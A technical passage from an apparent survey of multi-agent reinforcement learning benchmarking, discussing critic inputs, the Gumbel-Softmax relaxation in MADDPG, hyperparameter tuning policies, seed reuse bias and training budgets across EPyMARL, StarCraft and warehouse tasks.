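The centralised critic quickly learns that A with A gives a reward of 11. But while agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C, so agent 1 moves towards C. In experiments with 50 runs per method, both kinds of critic led the agents to C with C, which gives a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions found the reward of 11. In EPyMARL's 25-round version of the same game, IA2C, MAA2C, IPPO and MAPPO all scored 175, or 7 per round.

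A centralised critic can also make updates noisier. Suppose agent 1 picks cereal or pickles for breakfast, and agent 2 picks milk or vodka. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If agent 2 chooses at random, a decentralised critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralised critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. Lyu and colleagues proved that, when both critics are correct, the policy gradient has at least as much variance with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one.

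The variance result applies to critics that take actions as inputs and directly supply the actor's learning signal. It doesn't apply unchanged to MAA2C and MAPPO, which subtract a state value from the rewards received. In the breakfast game, IA2C and MAA2C would both use the reward minus its average of 1, so their updates would be equally noisy.

State-only critics like MAA2C's have a different weakness, which Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) analysed in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot has to deliver a shelf to whichever of two workstations is open and can first read a sign that shows which one it is. A correct delivery gives a reward of 1, so the robot's expected reward is 1 if it has read the sign and 0.5 if it has to guess. Reading the sign changes the robot's memory but nothing in the warehouse, so a state-only critic gives both situations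 the same value, which is 0.75 if the robot has read the sign on half of its visits to this state. Reading then appears to gain nothing, and the actor never learns to do it. A critic that receives both state and history can value the two situations at 1 and 0.5, so reading shows a gain of 0.5.

The paper recommends critics that use both state and history because they remove this bias, although their updates can be even noisier. MAPPO's agent-specific input partly provides this combination, particularly with a recurrent critic. Using more real rewards before the critic's estimate also reduces the bias. If the rewards are summed to the end of the episode, the state value serves only as a baseline, which doesn't bias the expected gradient because it doesn't depend on the agent's latest action.

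These results assume critics that have already learned correct values. Early in training, a decentralised critic is harder to train because its targets depend on teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The choice is therefore partly a trade-off between the easier training of a centralised critic and the less noisy updates of a decentralised one.

The 2021 experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, slightly favoured decentralised critics. The two critic types performed similarly in StarCraft and several other environments. In Dec-Tiger, where two agents should listen for a tiger before they open a door together, teams with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once. In Capture Target, enlarging the grid from 4×4 to 12×12 hurt the centralised version more. The 2024 experiments added state-based critics and again found no significant gaps on most tasks. Lyu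 and colleagues note that many popular benchmarks have little partial observability, so these benchmarks can't reveal much bias in a state-only critic.

### Matched pairs in EPyMARL

EPyMARL contains a useful test of critic inputs. IA2C and IPPO are versions of MAA2C and MAPPO whose critics receive only the agent's own history. Together the four algorithms form a two-by-two design, with the update rule on one side and the critic's input on the other. These are the peak returns that Papoudakis and colleagues reported, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds:

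| Task | IA2C | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4p (warehouse) | 6.54 ± 1.15 | 10.30 ± 1.48 | 19.78 ± 3.12 | 27.00 ± 1.80 |
| Tiny 4p (warehouse) | 26.34 ± 4.60 | 32.50 ± 9.79 | 31.82 ± 10.71 | 49.42 ± 1.22 |
| Tiny 2p (warehouse) | 8.18 ± 1.25 | 8.38 ± 2.59 | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 21.16 ± 1.50 |
| 3s5z (StarCraft) | 18.56 ± 1.31 | 19.95 ± 0.05 | 13.36 ± 2.08 | 20.39 ± 1.14 |
| MMM2 (StarCraft) | 10.70 ± 2.77 | 10.37 ± 1.95 | 11.37 ± 1.15 | 17.78 ± 0.44 |
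| corridor (StarCraft) | 18.59 ± 0.62 | 8.97 ± 0.29 | 17.97 ± 3.44 | 17.14 ± 4.39 |

On Small 4p, the centralised critic raised the return by 57% with the A2C update and by 37% with PPO. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots have to coordinate to avoid getting stuck in narrow passages that they can't fully observe. Two robots rarely block each other, which fits the small differences on Tiny 2p. The update rule mattered more than the critic's input on Small 4p. Switching from A2C to PPO roughly tripled the return with local critics and multiplied it by 2.6 with centralised ones.

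On the corridor map, the centralised critic more than halved A2C's return but made little difference to PPO's. With local critics, the two update rules scored about the same, so MAPPO's large lead over MAA2C on this map depends on the centralised critic and is not a general benefit of clipping and batch reuse.

An unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the corridor results, because the intervals are narrow. The cause could be bias from a state-based critic or the settings, which were tuned separately for each algorithm on 3s5z. The two algorithms in a pair may therefore differ in more than the critic's input. Repeating the corridor runs with several settings and with an agent-specific critic would help separate these causes.

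Across the 19 tasks outside the matrix games, MAA2C had the higher average on 11, IA2C on 5, and they tied on 3. MAPPO had the higher average on 12, IPPO on 5, and they tied on 2. Many of the differences are very small, particularly in foraging, where agents usually observe the whole grid. By this count, centralised critics have a modest advantage on these tasks, and the warehouse results suggest that it is largest when agents obstruct teammates they cannot see.

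A learner can also use joint information without neural networks. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of Q-learning in a game where two predators chase two prey on a grid. Independent learners stored a value for each of their own five actions. Central learners shared one table of values for all 25 joint actions and trained on the team's summed reward. The experiment used ten seeds and 200,000 episodes per run.

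Central learning did worse for both predators and prey, significantly so in all 24 comparisons on an 8×8 grid and in 22 of 24 on a 5×5 grid. The shared reward accounted for part of the difference. On the 5×5 grid with equally fast predators and prey, switching independent learners to the shared reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3.

The central learners averaged the joint values over their partner's possible actions before choosing, the same step that hides the best outcome in the Climb Game. When both predators instead took the joint action with the highest value in the table, they caught faster-moving prey 42% sooner in one setting on the small grid. On the large grid they took longer to catch prey this way, probably because in most situations they had never tried the joint action with the highest value.

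This study is weak evidence about MAPPO or MADDPG because it has no actors or neural networks, the two teams compete, and one predator can catch prey alone. Its finding about implementation is more widely useful. On the large grid, changing how the program chose between equally rated actions reversed the winner in four of six settings, even though the trained agents had all beaten random ones.

### Making discrete actions differentiable

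On discrete tasks, where there is nothing halfway between "turn left" and "load", MADDPG gets the slope its actor needs from the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation:

1. The actor outputs a score $\zeta_k$ for each action $k$.
2. The algorithm adds random noise $g_k$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and picks the action with the highest total. This selects action $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\zeta_k}$.
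3. A small change in the scores usually leaves this choice unchanged, so it has no useful slope. The algorithm also computes a smooth version, with a temperature $\tau$:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{(\zeta_k + g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\zeta_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

4. The critic receives the discrete choice, but the algorithm computes the actor's gradient as if the choice had been $y$.

As *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, MADDPG's actor produces random samples when it trains on a discrete task, so it is no longer deterministic.

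The gradient is biased because it is computed through the smooth vector $y$, while the agent takes a discrete action. If the totals for three actions are 1, 0.5 and 0, $y$ is about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at $\tau = 1$ and (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) at $\tau = 0.1$. A lower temperature brings $y$ closer to the discrete action, but it also makes most gradients tiny and a few very large. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance.

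The critic's slope can also mislead the actor. Let $a = 0$ mean "wait" and $a = 1$ mean "load", with true values of 0 and 1. The critic trains only on these two points. Both $Q = a$ and $Q = 3a^2 - 2a^3$ fit them, but the second curve is flat at both ends. An actor that learns from the second curve's slope at these points gets no signal to load, even though the critic values both actions correctly.

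### How much of MADDPG's deficit the relaxation explains

Papoudakis and colleagues blamed this bias for MADDPG's low scores in foraging and the warehouse. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) tested this explanation on nine of those tasks with five seeds each, comparing the original relaxation at $\tau = 1$ with four alternatives. The best was the Gapped Straight-Through estimator (GST), which replaces the noise in the smooth version with fixed adjustments that put the chosen action's score a set gap above all the others.

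The table shows peak returns for six of the tasks, next to the earlier EPyMARL scores:

| Task | MADDPG, EPyMARL | MADDPG, original relaxation | MADDPG, GST | MAA2C, EPyMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x10-3p-3f (foraging) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 15x15-3p-5f (foraging) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 15x15-4p-3f (foraging) | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 15x15-4p-5f (foraging) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
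| Tiny 2p (warehouse) | 0.44 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 8.38 |
| Tiny 4p (warehouse) | 0.54 | 2.68 | 4.16 | 32.50 |

GST improved MADDPG most on Tiny 4p, by 55%, but this closed only about 5% of the gap to MAA2C. On the four foraging tasks in the table, GST closed between 11% and 24% of the gap.

On all six tasks, the scores had already risen more between the EPyMARL experiments and the new baseline, which used the same relaxation. Tilbury and colleagues trained for 5 to 7.5 million steps, compared with 2 or 4 million in the earlier MADDPG runs, and gave each agent its own weights. They also describe a separate reward for each agent, so the training reward may have changed too. They did not set out to compare their scores with the earlier ones, and we can't separate the effects of these differences using the table. But it does show that MADDPG could do much better without changing the relaxation.

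The experiments suggest that bias plays a role, but the evidence is not very precise. Lowering the temperature, which reduces bias most directly, raised the return on Tiny 4p from 2.68 ± 0.49 to 3.18 ± 0.60, but these intervals overlap. GST also reduces variance, so its gain may not come from lower bias alone. Tilbury and colleagues also gave the alternatives an advantage by tuning the alternatives' additional settings while keeping the baseline's temperature at 1.

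The relaxation is therefore probably not the main reason MADDPG did better on the continuous VMAS tasks. Pshenitsyn and colleagues' robots also had continuous actions, which need no relaxation, but they almost never reached their goals with MADDPG. MADDPG may still suit continuous control for other reasons, but Tilbury and colleagues tested no continuous tasks.

A direct test would train MADDPG and MAPPO on both the discrete and the continuous version of the same VMAS task. MAPPO would serve as a control, because making actions discrete can change the task. For example, a robot that can only push at full strength in four directions may be unable to stop precisely. If switching to discrete actions lowered MADDPG's performance more than MAPPO's, the extra loss would be evidence against the relaxation, and adding GST would show how much of that loss a better estimator recovers. BenchMARL lists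 MADDPG as continuous only, so the experimenter would have to add a discrete version of the algorithm.

### Matched critics or published designs

A comparison meant to isolate an update rule can easily give the MAA2C and MAPPO critics the same inputs. The MADDPG and MASAC critics also need the joint action, so only their observations and state can match those of the other two. Adding the joint action to MAPPO's critic can bias the gradient, because the baseline would then depend on the agent's own action, and correcting for that would produce a different algorithm.

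Giving every algorithm the same critic input can still favour some of them. Concatenated observations are a convenient shared input because they are available in almost every environment, but they hurt MAPPO's performance on large StarCraft maps. The environment state is shorter but may hide the value of gathering information.

The argument for using published designs is that the critic's input is part of the algorithm, and someone choosing a complete package would never run MAPPO with an input known to hurt it. However, the published input often depends partly on what the test environment happened to provide. The particle tasks provide no global state, so Yu and colleagues followed the original MADDPG and concatenated the observations, for MAPPO as well as for the off-policy methods. In StarCraft they could build a better input, and removing its duplicate features took knowledge of the environment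 that MADDPG's designers had no occasion to use.

When comparing packages, it is therefore fairer to give every algorithm access to the same information than to copy each paper's critic. Each algorithm gets the same critic input options (concatenated observations, environment state, agent-specific state), and the same tuning effort goes into choosing among them. Yu and colleagues similarly included the critic's input among the implementation choices they tested for the baselines. They also ran QMIX with all agents' observations added to its usual global state, which reduces the risk of attributing the benefit of richer input to MAPPO's update rule.

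EPyMARL's two-by-two design can be extended to the off-policy algorithms to isolate the update rule. Bettini and colleagues provide IDDPG and ISAC, the versions of MADDPG and MASAC with local critics. Running each algorithm with both kinds of critic would show whether a ranking holds with both. This comparison would also help robot operators who have no simulator, and so no global state to train on, because they can only use the local versions.

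## Implementation details and tuning effort

Two experimenters can train MAPPO with the same reward, observations and critic inputs and still get very different scores. The algorithm's formulas don't fix the network size, the scaling of the critic's targets, the number of parallel simulators or the learning rate. Some of these choices are hyperparameters that experimenters tune, and others are code details that a paper may never mention. Either kind can change a score more than the choice of algorithm does.

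### Details that change MAPPO's score

Yu and colleagues varied several such details in MAPPO, including value normalisation, which deals with critic targets whose scale changes during training. In the landmark task Spread, episode returns range from below −200 to 0. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets, trains the critic on standardised targets, and converts the critic's output back before computing advantages. If the running mean is −150 and the standard deviation is 30, a target of −120 becomes 1, and a critic output of 0.5 means −135. Because it converts the output back, the method doesn't add a penalty for slowness, as reward standardisation can. Value normalisation was critical to good performance on Spread, helped on several StarCraft maps, and never hurt performance. If a codebase uses it in MAPPO but not in MAA2C, part of the performance gap between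 them comes from the normalisation.

MAPPO's performance also depends on the number of mini-batches. In single-agent robot control, PPO users commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and take a gradient step on each. When Yu and colleagues split MAPPO's batch into four parts, it failed to solve any of the StarCraft maps they selected for this test. Leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps.

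The number of parallel simulators is a hardware choice that also affects learning. MAPPO's batch contains the steps from all simulators, so eight simulators that run for 400 steps each give a batch of 3,200 steps, and 10 million environment steps make 3,125 batches. Doubling the number of simulators without shortening their runs doubles the batch size and halves the number of policy updates. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO's final performance was poor below a critical batch size, while a batch far above it could waste environment steps.

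Even the type of network depended on the map. The final settings use recurrent networks on most StarCraft maps but feedforward ones, which have no memory, on corridor and 6h vs 8z. On two other maps, a feedforward network receives the last four observations together.

### QMIX before and after tuning

The clearest evidence of what such details can do comes from QMIX, the Q-learning method whose published scores vary so much. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed details of its code and settings and measured win rates in StarCraft:

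| Detail | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | RMSProp to Adam | +100 points on corridor |
| Period of declining exploration | 100,000 to 500,000 steps | +38 points on 6h vs 8z, +23 on 3s5z vs 3s6z |
| Period of declining exploration | To 1,000,000 steps | Training collapses |
| Network width | 64 to 256 | +18 points on 3s5z vs 3s6z |
| Replay buffer | 20,000 to 5,000 episodes | More stable learning |
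| Parallel simulators | Fewer, with the same total data | Better final score, but slower and less stable training |

The optimiser uses gradients to update the network's weights. Hu and colleagues ran eight simulators in parallel and attribute Adam's advantage to its faster use of the large amount of data this produced. Switching to Adam might matter less with one simulator.

They then tuned QMIX separately for each map. Their results put the comparison between QMIX and MAPPO in a different light. The table shows median win rates in percent, with MAPPO using its pruned critic input:

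| Map | MAPPO, Yu | QMIX, Yu | QMIX untuned, Hu | QMIX with general settings, Hu | QMIX tuned per map, Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h vs 8z | 88.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| 27m vs 30m | 93.8 | 39.1 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 84.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

In Yu and colleagues' own runs, MAPPO leads QMIX by 79 points on the 6h vs 8z map. It would lead Hu and colleagues' QMIX with general settings by 4 points, and would trail the version they tuned for that map. The two papers differ in more than tuning, so the table is not a basis for ranking the algorithms. But it shows that a 79-point gap is well within the range that settings and code can produce.

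The exploration period is one likely reason for the low QMIX score. Yu and colleagues fixed it at 50,000 steps for QMIX and MADDPG and did not include it in their search. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 steps on 6h vs 8z, even in their general settings.

Tuning also changed the ranking of QMIX and its successors. Several later algorithms modify how QMIX combines the agents' values, and their papers reported better StarCraft results than QMIX's. Hu and colleagues searched for general settings for each algorithm on two maps, using the same search pattern, and tested the best settings on nine hard maps. QMIX averaged 94.9%, ahead of Qatten (92.7%), QPLEX (92.5%) and WQMIX (90.5%). These results cast doubt on the earlier claims that QMIX was worse, though the gaps are too small, with five training runs per algorithm, to establish that it is better.

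An ablation, which removes one component at a time, can show whether an improvement comes from the new idea or from implementation details. Gorsane and colleagues found no ablation in roughly 40% of the 2021 papers they surveyed.

### Shared or separate weights

With parameter sharing, all agents use one set of network weights. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with and without it on ten StarCraft maps. On the easy map 1c3s5z, the win rate was 100.0% with sharing and 99.1% without. Separate weights cut the win rate from 89.1% to 44.4% on 5m vs 6m, from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h vs 8z, and from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2.

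These gaps are larger than most differences between algorithms, but they may exaggerate the benefit of sharing weights if the version with separate weights used settings chosen for the shared version.

Papoudakis and colleagues ran all nine of their algorithms with and without parameter sharing. Averaged over algorithms and tasks, sharing raised the normalised return in every environment except the matrix games. The average differences don't look statistically significant, but some individual differences do, particularly in the particle tasks Speaker-Listener and Tag. In foraging and the warehouse, sharing helped most in the tasks with the sparsest rewards, which had large grids or few agents.

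Sharing a network probably helps because each weight is trained on more data. If four robots share a network, every environment step provides four training examples, and all four robots learn from one robot's rare delivery. Sharing works less well when agents need very different skills, because one network then has to learn them all.

A comparison can easily mix the effect of sharing policy weights with that of the algorithm. In the 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, agents share weights under every algorithm except HAPPO, so HAPPO's results on those tasks reflect both its update rule and its separate weights. All four algorithms compared here can run with shared or separate weights, so an experimenter can use the same setting for all of them or tune it for each.

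### Identical settings are not equal treatment

Giving every algorithm the same settings is fair for details that mean the same thing in each algorithm, such as the actor's inputs, but not for settings whose effect depends on the rest of the algorithm.

If MAA2C uses MAPPO's batch of 3,200 steps, it takes 3,125 gradient steps over 10 million environment steps, while MAPPO with ten epochs takes 31,250. MAA2C would probably do better with smaller batches, a higher learning rate, or both. If the experimenter rules out these changes to keep the settings equal, the comparison only shows how well MAA2C performs with MAPPO's settings.

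Hu and colleagues made the networks similar in size to compare the algorithms on an equal footing. They reduced the critic in LICA, an actor-critic method, from about 29.7 million weights to 389,000. LICA then averaged only 29.2% on the hard maps. The low score could mean that LICA is a weak algorithm that had relied on a huge network, or that it needs a large critic to work. Testing both critic sizes with the same hyperparameter search would help distinguish between these explanations.

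Equal tuning effort avoids this problem, because each algorithm can find the settings that suit it. The effort is harder to equalise than it sounds, though. Yu and colleagues re-implemented MADDPG, made sure that it matched or exceeded its originally reported performance, and describe its grid search as equivalent in size to MAPPO's. For the particle tasks, the values they list multiply out as follows:

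| | Settings in common | Settings of its own | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 32 | 72 (epochs, mini-batches, clipping) | 2,304 |
| MADDPG | 32 | 3 (speed of the target networks) | 96 |

The search grids for MADDPG and MAPPO both include the learning rate, the activation function, the scale of the initial weights and the type of network. If the search covered the full grids, MAPPO got 24 times as many trials, entirely because its grid also includes settings that MADDPG doesn't have. The search could have included other MADDPG settings, such as the size of the replay buffer, which stayed at 5,000 episodes. More trials might not have changed MADDPG's result much, but MAPPO's lead over it on one of the three particle tasks would be stronger evidence if the two searches had been the same size.

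### Four tuning policies

Four of the benchmark studies handled tuning in different ways, and each policy favours a different kind of algorithm.

| Study | Policy | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Grid search on one task per environment, then the same settings on its other tasks | Algorithms whose settings carry over between tasks |
| Bettini and colleagues | Settings fine-tuned for each environment | Algorithms that need careful tuning |
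| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Original authors' settings or library defaults | Algorithms developed on similar tasks |
| Pant and Yu | Defaults from the source papers, frozen for all 20 environments | Algorithms that tolerate many settings or adjust their own |

Papoudakis and colleagues trained each hyperparameter combination with three seeds and kept the one with the highest peak return. Tuning on one task per environment is close to what a user with a family of similar tasks would do, but the chosen task may not represent the family. Speaker-Listener, the tuning task for the particle environment, has two agents with different roles, while the agents in Spread all do the same job. Hu and colleagues' results suggest how much performance could be lost. On 3s5z vs 3s6z, QMIX reached 75% with general settings and 93% with settings for that map, even though the map was one of the two used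 for tuning the general settings.

Bettini and colleagues released their fine-tuned settings, so others can rerun the experiments exactly. Their paper doesn't say how the search worked or how many trials each algorithm got. Without this information, readers can't tell whether MASAC, MADDPG and MAPPO performed best in VMAS because of their critics or because they were tuned more.

Papadopoulos and colleagues took the settings for MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX from EPyMARL, and those for the seven newly added algorithms from the original papers. This keeps the results comparable with published ones. However, EPyMARL comes from the group that released the foraging and warehouse environments, while EMC and MASER were developed on StarCraft. The poor results of those two methods in other environments may therefore be partly due to settings chosen for StarCraft.

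Papadopoulos and colleagues give two further reasons for not tuning, which are less convincing. They say preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but they report no numbers for these tests, and the effects in StarCraft were very large. They also say their score uses the best late policy of each run. This keeps a late drop in performance from lowering an algorithm's score, but it doesn't help if a run never learned because its learning rate was wrong.

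Pant and Yu's rule helps in choosing an algorithm when there is no budget for tuning. It favors soft actor-critic methods with automatic temperature tuning, because they adjust an important setting during the run. It disadvantages algorithms whose defaults come from tasks with much smaller rewards. If an algorithm fails under this rule, its defaults don't work on the task, but other settings might.

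### The best of k configurations

The amount of tuning can decide which algorithm wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, a paper on language processing, proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of configurations tried. Suppose an experimenter draws $k$ configurations at random and keeps the best. If $V$ is the score of one random configuration, the expected best score is

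$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_k] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^k - P(V < v)^k\big)$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of the $k$ scores is exactly $v$.

Consider two invented algorithms on a warehouse task. Half of algorithm A's configurations deliver 10 shelves per episode and half deliver 14. Algorithm B delivers 4 shelves with 90% of its configurations and 20 with the remaining 10%. The formula gives $14 - 4 \times 0.5^k$ for A and $20 - 16 \times 0.9^k$ for B:

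| Configurations tried, $k$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 18.1 |

A is the better choice with fewer than ten tuning trials, and B is better with ten or more. Two papers that tuned both algorithms equally, one with five trials and the other with 20, would report opposite rankings, and both would be right. If a paper tried 20 configurations of B but only five of A, B would win by four shelves, even though A wins when both get five.

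Dodge and colleagues found a real case of this when they ran 50 random trials each for a logistic regression and a neural network that classify the sentiment of sentences. The regression had the higher expected accuracy with a budget of up to about ten trials, and the network did with a larger one. In another of their experiments, which measured the budget in time, they compared three methods. One was best with under two hours, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

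Drawing this curve requires no extra training runs, because the scores from a random search are enough. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) defines the quantity to estimate as the expected maximum of $k$ independent scores. Dodge and colleagues estimate it from $B$ scores by replacing the probabilities in the formula with the observed fractions. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ times from the $B$ scores with replacement, which makes the estimate too low for large $k$. With $B = k = 20$, the 20 draws miss the best score 36% of the time. Averaging the maximum over all sets of $k$ different scores avoids this bias.

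The curve also depends on the ranges the search covers. Suppose the experimenter knows roughly where B works and narrows the ranges until 20% of its configurations are good. B's expected best score after five trials rises from 10.6 to 14.8, and it now beats A. Prior knowledge of an algorithm is therefore a form of tuning effort, and it usually favours the method the experimenters invented or know best. Experimenters can limit this advantage by using published settings to fix the ranges for every algorithm before the search.

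Giving each algorithm the same number of trials, $k$, covers less of MAPPO's search space than of MAA2C's, because MAPPO has more settings. A user would face the same difficulty, so the score should reflect it when the aim is to choose a package. When the aim is to isolate an update rule, the experimenter can fix the settings that should behave alike across algorithms and use the $k$ trials to tune the rest, such as the learning rate and batch size. Value normalisation, like reward standardisation, is then on for every algorithm or for none.

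### Tuning runs reused as final runs

A hyperparameter search selects configurations partly by chance, because returns vary between training runs. Suppose 20 configurations of an algorithm all have a true average return of 10, and the standard deviation between runs is 2. With three runs each, the highest of the 20 averages will be about 12.2, although that configuration is no better than the others.

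If the experimenter trains the winning configuration with five new seeds, the expected average is 10, the correct value. If the final five seeds include the three from the search and the code is deterministic, the lucky runs are repeated and the expected average is 11.3. Searching over 100 configurations raises that biased average to 11.7.

This bias remains when both algorithms reuse their seeds. It grows with the number of configurations, which favors the algorithm with the larger search, and with the variation between runs, which favors the less consistent algorithm. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the 20 equal configurations would yield 12.6. Dodge and colleagues note that the random seed can count as one of the settings in a search. An experimenter who selects a configuration that won partly because of its seed has therefore tuned the seed too.

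Tuning and final runs should use separate lists of seeds, so that lucky tuning runs don't inflate the final scores. Luck also inflates the expected-best-score curve when each configuration has only a few runs, so the reported score for each $k$ should come from new runs of the chosen configuration.

The 25 tasks in EPyMARL's results include the four used for tuning. Running the chosen settings on new seeds removes the advantage of settings that scored well by luck during tuning, but the settings still suit these four tasks better than the others. Reporting the four tasks separately from the other 21 would show how well each algorithm's settings carry over to tasks they weren't tuned on.

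### Is a failure a tuning artefact?

An algorithm that fails completely may need more tuning, or it may be unable to learn the task. Recent experiments by Pant and Yu show how to investigate which explanation is correct, and how hard it is to settle the question.

MADDPG and two of its variants had failed in Pant and Yu's environment about the Apache project. One possible cause was the critic's default learning rate of 0.001, about three times that of the soft actor-critic method in the same suite. To test this, Pant and Yu trained the three algorithms under all three rewards with critic learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. They used five seeds and kept all other settings fixed, for a total of 135 runs of 100,000 steps each.

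All 135 runs broke down at step 120. Lowering the rate a hundredfold made no difference, so the default rate is very unlikely to be the cause of this early failure. The design is worth copying because it varies a specific suspected setting over a wide range within each algorithm and reward, and keeps the runs short since the failure comes early.

The short test of the critic's learning rate has no condition in which training succeeds. In the main study, most of the three algorithms' runs with the private reward avoided a breakdown, but in the short test every run with the same reward and the default learning rate broke down. Pant and Yu attribute the difference to the warm-up, the number of steps that the program collects before it first updates the critic, which was longer in the main study. But the warm-up is also a setting, so the breakdown may still be a tuning artefact, caused by the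 warm-up rather than the critic's learning rate.

The test also doesn't rule out an effect of the reward, although Pant and Yu conclude that it does. It shows that the networks can break down under the private reward when the warm-up is short. With the longer warm-up, the only runs that didn't break down used the private reward. A follow-up could vary the warm-up at the default learning rate, starting from the main study's value so that some runs succeed.

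In the same report, Pant and Yu ran a smaller test of this kind on a two-dimensional task where IPPO's agents learned to claim none of the value they had created together. They suspected too little exploration and tried four weights for the entropy bonus, from half to twenty times the default, but most seeds ended the same way at every weight. This suggests that a larger entropy bonus doesn't prevent the collapse in this range. It doesn't establish that the collapse is structural, as they call it, because they left the learning rate, batch size and clipping at their defaults.

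## Training budgets and convergence speed

After tuning, an experimenter has to decide how long to train each algorithm. Two algorithms that take the same number of environment steps can differ severalfold in gradient updates and hours of computing. Off-policy algorithms usually learn more from each step, and on-policy algorithms usually get through steps faster, so which one performs better can depend on the unit used to measure the training budget.

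### Steps, updates, hours and compute

Environment steps measure experience regardless of the computer used. But if a program counts each agent's action separately, a team of ten reaches "ten million steps" after one million joint actions.

The number of gradient updates measures how often the networks change. With the earlier example settings (batches of 3,200 steps and ten epochs), MAPPO makes 62,500 updates in 20 million steps. MADDPG, with one update per 100 steps, makes 20,000 updates in 2 million steps. Matching the number of updates would not equalize the work either, since each MAPPO update processes 3,200 steps of experience and each MADDPG update processes 1,024.

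Wall-clock time is how long the experimenter waits. It includes simulation and learning, and it depends on the hardware and what else is running on the machine. Pant and Yu raised GPU use on an eight-GPU machine from about 55% to about 90%, mainly by changing how they assigned training runs to GPUs.

Total compute is the sum of the time used by all processors. Papoudakis and colleagues used five CPU cores for each StarCraft run and one for every other run, so an hour of StarCraft training took five CPU hours. Their final experiments took 138,916 CPU hours, or nearly 16 years on a single core, excluding the hyperparameter search.

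Evaluation episodes normally don't count towards the step budget, but they still take time. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 32 episodes after every 10,000 training steps, which comes to 64,000 episodes over 20 million steps. Warehouse episodes last 500 steps, so evaluation there would take 32 million steps, more than the training. Papoudakis and colleagues' schedule of 41 evaluations with 100 episodes each takes about 2 million steps in the warehouse. That equals 5% of the training steps for an on-policy algorithm and half of those for an off-policy algorithm.

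### Ten times the steps, or the same number

In the EPyMARL experiments, on-policy algorithms trained for ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, with 20 million versus 2 million in the particle and foraging tasks and 40 million versus 4 million in StarCraft and the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that on-policy algorithms need more samples because they have no replay buffer, but aren't generally slower if the simulator is reasonably fast. Gorsane and colleagues adopted the same ratio in their 2022 protocol, with defaults of 20 million steps for on-policy algorithms and 2 million for off-policy ones.

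Papadopoulos and colleagues rejected it in 2025. To make the comparison fair, they gave every algorithm the same number of steps on a given task, from 5 million in the image-based games to 100 million in two of the Overcooked kitchens. They also published average training times, which make it possible to check the tenfold rule. The last two columns show how many times QMIX's steps each on-policy algorithm could take in the same number of hours:

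| Benchmark | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX (off-policy) | Equal-time factor, MAA2C | Equal-time factor, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1 h | 2 h | 8 h | 8 | 4 |
| Spread | 2 h | 3 h | 15 h | 7.5 | 5 |
| Warehouse | 9 h | 12 h | 46 h | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Pressure Plate | 4 h | 7 h | 22 h | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Overcooked | 19 h | 28 h | 86 h | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Image-based games | 95 h | 82 h | 40 h | 0.4 | 0.5 |

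On the five benchmarks without images, QMIX took three to eight times as many hours as the on-policy algorithms for the same number of steps. Giving the on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps as QMIX would have overcorrected for this difference. On foraging, for example, MAPPO would have needed about 20 hours, compared with 8 for QMIX. The times are rounded to whole hours, so the ratios for foraging and Spread are rough.

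In the image-based games, on-policy algorithms take longer to train than off-policy ones, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the long off-policy times in the other environments to the replay buffer, since the algorithm has to process experience from many past episodes. With images, every observation must first pass through a large pre-trained vision network on the GPU, which they suggest works poorly with the parallel simulators used in on-policy training. Training MAPPO for ten times as many steps on these games would have taken more than a month.

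These times are for QMIX, and MADDPG or MASAC could be faster or slower. In Pant and Yu's six-agent Apache environment, MASAC averaged 16.1 hours for a million steps, while M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, took about 92 hours, so applying a single factor to all off-policy algorithms can't equalise their training time.

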